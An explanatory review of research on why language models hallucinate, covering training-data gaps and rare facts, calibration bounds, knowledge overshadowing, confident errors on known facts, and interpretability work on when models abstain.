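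Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who answered similar questions with the relevant Wikipedia text at hand did best on the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every document relevant to a selection of questions, about 30% of the training text, and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so training on those documents seems to cause the right answers.

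*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights got about 15% right, and the far larger GPT-3 got 19%. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. The models did better on some obscure facts that follow a partial pattern, such as a person's nationality, which they could often guess from the name.

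These are old models, and newer ones do better. GPT-3 got 35% of all PopQA questions right. In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), two small recent models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were right in 47% and 56% of the answers they gave. Their error rates are still high, and they are a good test of whether confidence falls when facts are rare.

If rarity causes errors, counting how often phrases occur in the training text might help predict them. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using a model whose 1.3 trillion training tokens are public. They compared the counts for phrases in each question and answer with the probability the model gave its answer. For questions the model had to answer from memory, phrase counts from the question reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. The model's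 probability predicted errors better on every test. On a balanced set of trivia answers, probability alone identified 76% correctly as right or wrong, and adding the counts raised this to 78%.

Phrase counts are a crude measure of whether a text states a fact, so better counts might predict errors more accurately. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses statistics from the training text to measure uncertainty and decide when to search for documents. But if a model's probabilities predict errors better than phrase counts do, the model itself contains some information about what it has failed to learn.

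### Are these errors confident?

The theorems concern how often a model is wrong, not how sure it is. In the earlier birthday example, a model that gives 1 January a probability of 100% for every person whose birthday is missing is wrong about as often as a model that spreads its probability over 365 dates. But δ is about 0.997 for the first model, so its singleton bound drops to zero, while the bound still guarantees errors from the second.

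The best-supported argument that gaps cause errors assumes the model is calibrated. If a birthday is missing from the training data, a calibrated model would naturally give every date the same small probability. Two samples would then agree less than 0.3% of the time, so asking twice would expose the error, as with the chemist's birthday. This is a serious problem for the claim that gaps cause *confident* errors, if "confident" refers to probability.

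However, calibration doesn't quite guarantee this. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 people and has learned 900 of them. For each person, it gives one date a probability of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other dates. The 90% date is correct for the 900 people whose birthdays it learned and arbitrary for the other 100. Almost exactly 90% of the dates given 90% confidence are therefore right, and the model is calibrated even by Kalai and Vempala's strict definition. Yet it is as confident about the birthdays it never learned as about those it did. A model's uncertainty reveals the gaps in its knowledge only if the model can also tell which people are unfamiliar.

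Pretraining rewards a model for learning to distinguish the dates it knows from those it doesn't. The average penalty in this example is about 0.91. If the model gave the 900 known dates a probability of 100% and spread its guesses evenly across the possible dates for the other 100 people, the penalty would fall to 0.59. Experiments are needed to show how well real models make this distinction.

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew. It replied "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong.

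A larger test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models from late 2025 answer each question twice, then had the same model judge whether its two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the model abstained. The published scores work out as follows:

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
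|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Checking against a single extra sample removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. Most of those three models' errors were therefore not confident, if confidence means giving the same answer consistently. But 9% to 20% of all questions still received a wrong answer that passed the check. Nobody counted how often these facts appear in the models' training data, so the test can't show which errors came from gaps in that data.

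PopQA includes a measure of popularity, and most of its questions are about obscure subjects. Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to report a confidence level with each answer, then kept only the 56% of answers with the highest levels. This removed 66% of the wrong answers and kept 82% of the right ones. Stated confidence therefore helps distinguish right from wrong answers about rare facts, though a third of the remaining answers were still wrong.

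Other findings suggest that models are too sure of facts they haven't learned well. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested models on facts about how things are related and found that confidence scores based on the models' probabilities were consistently too high, regardless of the model or how it was pretrained. Consistency across different phrasings of the same question was the best-calibrated measure. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that commercial models are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. A model with that pattern could look well calibrated on average while being much too sure about obscure facts.

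Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 0.765. Confidence tended to be higher when the wrong answer was better known or more closely associated with the subject, which suggests that competing common facts contribute to confident errors.

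They measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. This probably inflates that number, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first. Suppose a model gives the first token of a wrong director's name a probability of 30% and each of the two remaining tokens 100%. The average is about 77%, but the probability of the whole name is only 30%. Sampling ten answers would very likely produce other directors' names too.

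Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, can make a model seem less certain of facts than it is. *TailNLG* (2026) presents evidence that perplexity is higher for little-known subjects than for famous ones. This fits the idea that models are less certain about rare facts, but a rare name is also hard to predict, even for a model that has learned the facts about the person.

Missing and rare facts clearly cause errors, and many of those errors show up in a model's probabilities or in its answers when it is asked the same question several times. There is much weaker evidence that rarity alone makes a model assign high probability to a falsehood.

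### Escaping the bound by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is not inevitable for every model, since one that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood. They add a slightly more useful example, a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone.

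Abstaining avoids the bound because it makes the model's miscalibration, δ, large. Suppose the model gives the right date for the 900 of the 1,000 people whose birthdays it has learned and outputs "I don't know" for the other 100. If the training text always states a date, the model's output differs from the text in 10% of cases. This 10% miscalibration cancels the 10% minimum error rate that the missing birthdays would otherwise impose.

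Adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not have the same effect, because a calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in the text and would otherwise still guess. The singleton bound already accounts for abstentions in the text.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that models which don't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, meaning that their output doesn't closely match their training text. A model can lose this match without becoming a worse judge of its own answers. In the example, the model is certain of 900 answers and all 900 are right, so its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly.

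In practice, post-training may damage that judgement too. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The theorem doesn't require this weaker match, and it's impossible to tell from the comparison alone whether it came from teaching the model to avoid false statements or from some other part of the training.

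The harder problem is getting a model to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest. Zong and colleagues told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain about a PopQA question, and later made them guess at the questions they had declined. GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite withheld 47% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model, attempted only 0.2% of the questions.

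## Skewed training data and facts that crowd out others

A model that has never learned someone's birthday tends to give a different date each time. But when a question closely resembles a more common one whose answer the model has learned, the model may give that answer with high probability, so asking again won't expose the error.

### A hundred mentions against one

Suppose the training text has 100 sentences naming Haruki Murakami as the favourite for the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and one naming Jon Fosse as the winner. All 101 are true. They share nearly all their words, and only "favourite" or "winner" indicates which name should follow.

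A model that uses this one word will give Fosse a probability close to 100% when asked who won. A model that uses only the shared words will give Murakami a probability of 100/101, or 99%, whichever question it is asked. If a user asks the second model ten times who won, there is a 90% chance that all ten answers name Murakami.

Learning the distinction reduces the model's training penalty only slightly. If the model uses only the shared words, its average penalty for predicting the name is about 0.06. If the text named each writer equally often, that penalty would be about 0.69, and learning the distinction would reduce it by more than twelve times as much. A model that uses only the shared words is even calibrated on these sentences, since 99% of the names it gives with 99% confidence are right, but all its errors are about the one rare fact.

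This error, in which a more common fact displaces a similar but rarer one, is called *overshadowing*. It differs from the errors behind the singleton bound because the training text includes Fosse's win, so a model with perfect memory would answer correctly.

Overshadowing can also be partial. If a model's prediction is an even mixture of the two above, it gives Murakami a probability of about 50%, and ten samples will almost certainly include both names. The error is confident only if the common pattern almost completely displaces the rare fact.

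### Training sets with planted imbalances

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such imbalances in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 410 million to 7 billion weights, on invented facts, so the models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. One task was to identify where an event took place. For every event with a rare answer, such as Istanbul, the training set contained 10, 25, 50 or 100 with a common answer, such as Dubai. Other tasks were to identify when an event happened, what gender a person was, or who was *not* a renowned physicist.

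The researchers measured a *relative hallucination rate*:

relative rate = (share of rare questions that get the common answer) / (share of common questions that get the common answer)

For example, if a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 63% of the Istanbul events, the relative rate is 63/90, or 70%. Dividing by 90% adjusts for the model not having fully learned the common fact. A relative rate of 100% means the model gives the common answer as often when that answer is wrong as when it is right. Other wrong answers, such as "Paris", don't count toward the rate.

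Llama 2 7B, one of the largest models in the experiment, had these relative rates:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Place of an event | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Negation | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random strings of tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

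The smallest model, Pythia 410M, had lower rates, but they also rose with the imbalance, from 16.5% to 26.3% for times and from 30.4% to 60.0% for places.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, describes the group's training sets in more detail. In the tasks written in ordinary language, each set had exactly one rare statement, and only the number of common statements changed with the ratio of common to rare statements. Errors still rose with the ratio, so a fact's rarity can't be the whole explanation, and competition from the common statements matters too. However, each task had only ten such sets at each ratio, so each error rate depends on few rare facts.

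### A proposed law

The follow-up proposes that the relative rate R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, L is a measure of length, and S is the number of weights in the model. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each equation describes the effect of changing one of these three quantities while the other two stay fixed. Each doubling of P should add the same number of percentage points to R.

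The 2024 figures for places follow this pattern closely. Llama's rate rose by 23.2 points between 10:1 and 100:1. A straight line between those two results, with the ratio on a logarithmic scale, predicts rates of 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1. The measured rates were 59.4% and 67.8%. But the same line would pass 100% at about 1,300:1, so the law can only hold over a limited range.

The length L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact. When Zhang and colleagues prompted a model with "A famous singer in North Korea is", it named Kim Jong Un, a politician. Only one of the prompt's seven words, "singer", rules him out, so L is 7. They also asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when someone opened the box. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% to a short version of the question. When a longer description surrounded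 the word "dead", it answered 50%, which is the answer to the famous version with a living cat.

The equation for model size is the most surprising because it implies that larger models make more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning general patterns, which suppresses the exceptions. The evidence from 2024 is less clear. On random strings, the average rate for the Pythia models was 77.3% with 160 million weights, 78.4% with 1 billion and 82.1% with 2.8 billion. At a ratio of 10:1, the 1-billion model did better than the smallest one. The models used to derive the law also trained on no more than about 20 million tokens, compared with trillions for a chatbot. Larger models generally recall more facts from real text, so the law gives little reason to expect larger chatbots to hallucinate more overall.

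To test the law, the researchers fitted it to models trained from scratch on random strings, then used it to predict error rates after fine-tuning on ordinary sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, or about 4 percentage points for an actual rate of 50%. This is good for a law with so few constants, although the sentences had the same planted structure as the strings.

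They also give a theoretical bound on how badly a model can predict new examples of the *common* pattern. The bound tightens as the number of common examples grows, which fits the idea that the model overgeneralises this pattern, but it doesn't directly limit or predict errors on the rare fact. A 2024 experiment supports the overgeneralisation idea more directly. Increasing weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and usually helps models generalise, raised the hallucination rate.

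An overshadowed fact may still be in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this with CoDA, which hides a word in the question and compares the answer distributions with and without it. Suppose a model gives Murakami 80% and Fosse 20% for the full question, but 99% and 1% when "won" is hidden. Including "won" lowers Murakami's probability slightly and makes Fosse's 20 times as high, so CoDA selects Fosse. On random strings, CoDA raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. Many of the facts that seemed missing were therefore recoverable without more training data or a search.

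### Looking for the imbalance in real training text

Web text is much messier than planted facts, so Zhang and colleagues looked for overshadowing in a normally trained model. They prompted OLMo 7B and counted how often the relevant descriptions appeared in Dolma, its training dataset.

Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo named Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and none of female ones. By that count, the phrase was absent rather than rare, but OLMo could still name Li, so the count evidently missed relevant text. Dolma mentioned female nurses about 22 times as often as male nurses (112,177 to 5,124), and OLMo also made mistakes when asked for male nurses. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for relativity, OLMo answered Albert Einstein, even though the imbalance was only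 about 1.6:1.

The published probe has five prompts, and OLMo made errors on all of them. Without a range of similar prompts that the model answered correctly, the probe can't show whether errors become more common as the ratio rises. It does show that overshadowing is a plausible explanation for some errors in a real model, but the evidence that imbalance causes errors comes from the planted facts.

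### Error rates are not confidence

Neither set of experiments shows how confident these errors were. The main results report how often models gave the wrong common answer, and a relative rate of 70% could arise in different ways. If models recall the common fact perfectly, they might give the common answer with near certainty on 70% of rare questions and answer the rest correctly, or they might assign the common answer a 70% probability on every rare question. In the second case, ten sampled answers to the same question would all be the wrong common answer less than 3% of the time.

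In the 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared CoDA with several methods, including one that samples several answers and selects the most consistent one. On overshadowing questions, this method lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.4 points. This suggests that the wrong answer was the most common one in many of the samples. But an answer can be the most common with a probability of 40%, so the result doesn't show that the models were nearly unanimous.

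Ni and colleagues' earlier finding that models tend to be surer of better-known wrong answers also supports this explanation, although their measure probably overstates the models' confidence. The mechanism can clearly produce confident errors, but researchers still need to measure how often it does.

### Unknown unknowns

Well before chatbots, researchers studied how *classifiers*, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories, make confident errors on unfamiliar data. They call a low-confidence error a *known unknown* and a high-confidence error an *unknown unknown*.

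In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. One classifier was built to detect hate speech, which made up less than 0.1% of pages. If it missed 5% of those pages, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one miss. The researchers instead offered up to 50 cents per error, with larger rewards for errors the classifier made more confidently.

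About 27% of the pages that people submitted exposed an error in the hate speech classifier, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. In a quarter of the errors that people found, the classifier was 100% confident that an objectionable page was harmless. People were searching for such errors, so these figures don't measure how often they occur naturally. Another classifier could learn patterns in the errors, which suggests that the original one missed whole types of page.

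In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) deliberately produced similar errors by training classifiers on photographs of black dogs and of cats that were not black. Colour separated the two groups perfectly, so a classifier could learn to use colour alone and confidently label a white dog a cat. The lack of white dogs in the training data didn't make it unsure, because every white animal there was a cat. The researchers' threshold for high confidence was 65%, well below the near certainty in the Murakami example.

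*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that some networks can become more confident as inputs become less familiar. These networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each.

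If we multiply an input by a growing number α, it eventually stays in one region, where each category's score changes linearly with α. If one category's score is 2α and the other's is α, the first category's probability is 1/(1 + e^−α), which is 73% when α is 1, 99.3% when α is 5 and 99.995% when α is 10. The theorem is that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two categories have scores that change identically.

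Some classifiers avoid this. Hein and colleagues proved that networks that base their scores on distance from training examples give all categories nearly equal probabilities when an input is far from every example. They also trained ReLU networks to have low confidence on images of noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category, somewhat like an "I don't know" option, whose probability exceeds the others when an input is far from the training data.

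The theorem doesn't carry over to language models. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. A language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and even a question about an obscure chemist uses mostly familiar ones. Language models also typically rescale their internal values at every layer, so those values can't simply grow with the input.

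The white dog is a better comparison. A classifier that uses colour and a language model that answers "Murakami" both apply a pattern that worked on nearly all their training data to a case where it fails. But the classifier has to divide 100% between two answers, while a language model can spread its probability over hundreds of dates or names, or decline to answer. The language model should therefore make this kind of confident error mainly when one wrong answer fits a strong pattern, and much less often when many wrong answers are equally plausible.

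### When the model has the facts

If overshadowing hides facts that a model has learned, the model should sometimes get a question wrong even though it can state every fact needed to answer it. Hu, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out.

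For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. A model that answers both correctly seems to have the facts it needs to choose Witten.

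They tested four models at lower and higher reasoning settings, without web access. In this table, "facts known" refers to the two separate questions, and confidence is the average of the models' self-reported scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and reasoning | Errors, all questions | Errors, both facts known | Errors, one fact known | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
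| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.9% | 72 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 27.7% | 88 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 85 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.0% | 93 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 97 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 99 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.0% | 91 | 84 |
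| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.2% | 36.7% | 91 | 81 |

Models did better in every case when they could recall both facts, but they still made errors. Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors came on questions where it had answered both separate questions correctly. Cases where it got both wrong were rare and made up at most 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, there were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

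The separate questions have yes-or-no answers, so the models probably guessed some of the "known" facts correctly. That could explain some of the errors, but missing knowledge can't easily explain why more reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% without any new information. Gemini's low rates deserve some caution because Gemini also helped write the questions.

The researchers built a second test of 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contains the decisive information. The choices resemble one many models get wrong, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The distance is short enough to walk, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. A missing fact is unlikely to explain these errors.

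Hu and colleagues explain both results with a mathematical model in which a correct and a misleading chain of associations compete. The misleading answer wins if its chain is more common in the training text and leads to its answer at least as reliably. But the proof assumes that once two candidates appear in a question, the question's other words don't change their relative odds. It therefore shows what happens when the decisive clue has no effect, but not why it has none. In a looser version, the prompt can multiply or divide each chain's weight by up to a factor of B. The misleading chain still wins if it is more than B² times as common as the correct one, or more than 25 times if B is 5.

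The researchers didn't measure how common these associations were in the training text, so the experiment can't confirm that frequency caused the errors. Their results did contradict a simpler explanation, that famous names crowd out obscure ones. In all eight settings, error rates were lower when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, judging by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the rates were 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues suspect that more specific associations compete instead, such as those linking a person to an award or a university.

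Most models reported confidence 6 to 21 points lower when they were wrong, but DeepSeek without reasoning reported the same confidence either way. The researchers tested other signals with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53, and another method that compares samples reached 0.58. Checking the answers against full profiles of both scientists reached 0.99.

Hu and colleagues attribute the weak results to errors that are often confident. This may be right, but an AUROC near 0.5 shows only that the model's uncertainty was about the same for right and wrong answers, and it could have been high for both. Either way, the model's uncertainty was almost no help in finding these errors, including on questions where it had learned both facts.

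### Which gaps produce consistent errors

In the strict sense, a gap is a fact that is missing entirely from the training text. Neither this definition nor the broader one used so far predicts whether a model's wrong answers will be consistent. That should depend mostly on whether the training text strongly supports a particular wrong answer. For example, an unrecorded birthday and an event after the knowledge cutoff are both strict gaps. Many dates are equally plausible for the birthday, but thousands of documents may give the same answer that was correct before the event.

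The table applies this reasoning to five cases. The expected consistency column covers only wrong answers, and all five of its entries are at least partly inferred, because none of these experiments measured consistency separately for each case.

| Case | Example | Strict gap? | Expected consistency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | A birthday that no training text states | Yes | Low, unless a similar fact suggests one answer | Inference from how a model that recognises unfamiliar people should spread its probability |
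| Rare | A birthday that the text states once | No, though the model may not retain it | Low, unless a common fact competes with it | Evidence that rarity goes with errors; inference about consistency |
| Overshadowed | Fosse's prize among many mentions of Murakami | No | Moderate to high, rising with the imbalance | Evidence from planted facts about error rates; inference about consistency |
| Outdated | The latest Summer Olympics, for a model whose training text ends before the 2024 Games | Yes, because the newer fact is absent | High, with the old answer repeated | Inference, though Lakkaraju and colleagues list change over time among the causes of unknown unknowns |
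| False but often repeated | The Great Wall as visible from the Moon | No, if the text also contains the correction | High | Inference from training that rewards predicting common statements, true or false |

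## Confident errors that do not come from gaps

If gaps in the training data fully explained confident errors, a model would be right about the facts it has learned, or at least unsure when it got them wrong. The questions about pairs of scientists cast doubt on this, but they tested each model's knowledge with yes-or-no questions, which it could often guess. Researchers have also run stricter tests and studied what happens inside a model when it answers and how developers grade its answers.

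### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer the question. Their procedure has three steps:

1. *Establish that the model knows the answer.* They asked each trivia question six times, once taking the most probable tokens and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known only if all six answers matched the reference answer.
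2. *Change the prompt slightly.* They put a short introduction before the question. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob only need to pass a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong.
3. *Measure certainty in the wrong answer.* They used the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy, which they calculated from repeated samples.

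An error counted as certain if its score passed a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. Using the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, would have lowered the threshold, and more errors would have counted as certain.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors passed. The researchers tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion weights, and the largest made errors with at least as much certainty as a smaller model from the same family. Post-training made the problem worse. About 20% of base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 50%. After post-training, about 20% had a probability of at least 90%.

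These are shares of the errors on known facts, and such errors were uncommon. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, base Mistral got 691 of 19,607 known questions (3.5%) wrong after the child's introduction. If a fifth of those errors were certain, they affected about 0.7% of the known questions. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors to avoid counting reworded correct answers as wrong.

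Some of the errors were very confident. When asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, the post-trained Mistral normally answered Scholastic. After the child's introduction, it answered J.K. Rowling with 99% probability and almost no semantic entropy, meaning that its sampled answers agreed. When asked who wrote the song "The Climb", Llama 8B named Miley Cyrus, who sang it, instead of the songwriter. Both errors look like overshadowing, since the models gave the name most closely tied to the book or song instead of the one the question asked for.

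Other examples are less convincing. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, one model named Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. This was marked wrong because the reference answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s series. The filters could remove rewordings of the reference answer but not a second correct answer, so some of the high-certainty errors are probably correct answers.

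The same questions tended to produce certain errors after both introductions, so these errors weren't random noise. For base Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a certain error after either introduction did so after both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. But the figure for its *least* certain errors was 23%, so most of the overlap comes from some questions being prone to error, whatever the model's certainty. The post-trained version showed a clearer difference, 36% against 14%.

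In the final version of the paper, Simhi and colleagues report that existing remedies worked less well on these errors than on hallucinations in general, and that a method based on a correctness probe did better. A simpler check, asking the question without its surrounding context, might also work. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't expose the Rowling error, but leaving out the child's introduction would, because the model had answered the plain question correctly six times out of six. The Great Wall error is harder to catch, since no plainer version of that question gets the right answer.

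A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used prompts closer to everyday requests, since few people introduce a question with a story about Alice and Bob. With these prompts, three models gave wrong answers to 3.7% to 5.2% of the TriviaQA questions they could otherwise answer correctly. The range was 7.1% to 10.6% for Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Telling the model to be truthful did not help. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

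The researchers also checked whether their division into known and unknown questions was meaningful. They used *steering*, which shifts the model's internal state in the direction that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has them. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had failed all six times.

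Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of errors that involve facts the model knows. Llama answered 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly every time and 30.6% never. An everyday prompt made it miss 5.2% of the questions it knew, or 3.4% of all questions. If it also kept failing the 30.6%, errors on known facts made up about a tenth of all its errors. The same calculation gives 8% to 9% for the other two models, and 4% to 5% on Natural Questions.

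### Errors that a different wording repairs

A model that fails a question six times may still have the answer, because another wording might produce it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They repeated factual questions that a model had got wrong, using up to 30 paraphrases with several instructions and sampling settings, and checked that the paraphrases gave no hints.

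If any attempt produced the right answer, the error was recoverable, which the researchers call a "semantic illusion". If no attempt was right and none expressed doubt, it was persistent, or a "confabulation". They put a question in a separate category if no attempt was right but at least one expressed doubt. With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows:

| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Doubt expressed |
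|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction also invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

A single right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, so the figure of more than 60% may overstate how many errors had nothing to do with missing facts. On the median recoverable question, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt will be right at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time, and at least once in 30 attempts 79% of the time. A model could easily show this pattern on a fact it learned weakly because its training text rarely mentioned it.

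The share of errors that involve known facts therefore depends on how knowing is defined. It is a tenth or less on trivia questions if knowing requires six right answers out of six, but above 60% if one right answer to any wording is enough. Kim and colleagues describe their labels as diagnostics that depend on the prompts tried, not as fixed properties of a model. Trying more paraphrases can only move an error from persistent to recoverable.

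The second row is more informative about gaps. Adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" cut the persistent share from 36% to 4%. With that instruction, the models expressed doubt at least once on most of the questions they could not answer in any wording. These questions are the most likely to reflect missing facts, so the models evidently had some information about what they were missing, and their confident wording depended heavily on the instruction.

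The few errors that persisted after that invitation were hard to detect. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, which on average missed 50% of the persistent errors and 36% of the recoverable ones, although results varied widely between detectors. The same methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 2% of the persistent ones.

### Answering when the model should abstain

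A model that has never learned someone's birthday could still say "I don't know". Research on models' internal workings offers some reasons why it may give a date instead.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced how *features*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence one another. They found that this model declines to answer by default, because a circuit that leads to "I don't have enough information" is active for any question. When a question mentions a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities becomes active and suppresses that circuit, so the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines.

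To confirm that these features control the behaviour, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while asking the model about Batkin. The model then answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Suppose the little-known chemist from the earlier example appears as a co-author in hundreds of reference lists, but no training text gives her birthday. The model then has no correct date to give, but her familiar name may switch off the default and cause it to answer anyway.

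A larger gap can therefore be safer than a smaller one. If the training text had never mentioned the chemist, the model would have even less information about her but would be more likely to decline to answer. A model's estimate of whether it has the information helps catch missing facts only if it tracks the particular fact and not just the name.

Suppressing "can't answer" also doesn't determine which answer the model gives, so the mechanism explains confident wording better than high probability for a particular answer. The chess example suggests that an invented answer can sometimes be stable, but it involves only one name under artificial conditions. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so these experiments can't show what share of hallucinations begins with a familiar name.

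Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used questions that have no definite answer and questions whose accompanying text leaves out the information needed. Just before a model writes its first token, they calculated a margin:

Δ = (score of the likeliest token that begins an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention)

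A model converts scores into probabilities. In one example, the most likely start of an answer scored 3.25 higher than the most likely start of an abstention, which made it e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable. The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about which questions they should decline. But this information often did not change their behaviour, and the margin still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average.

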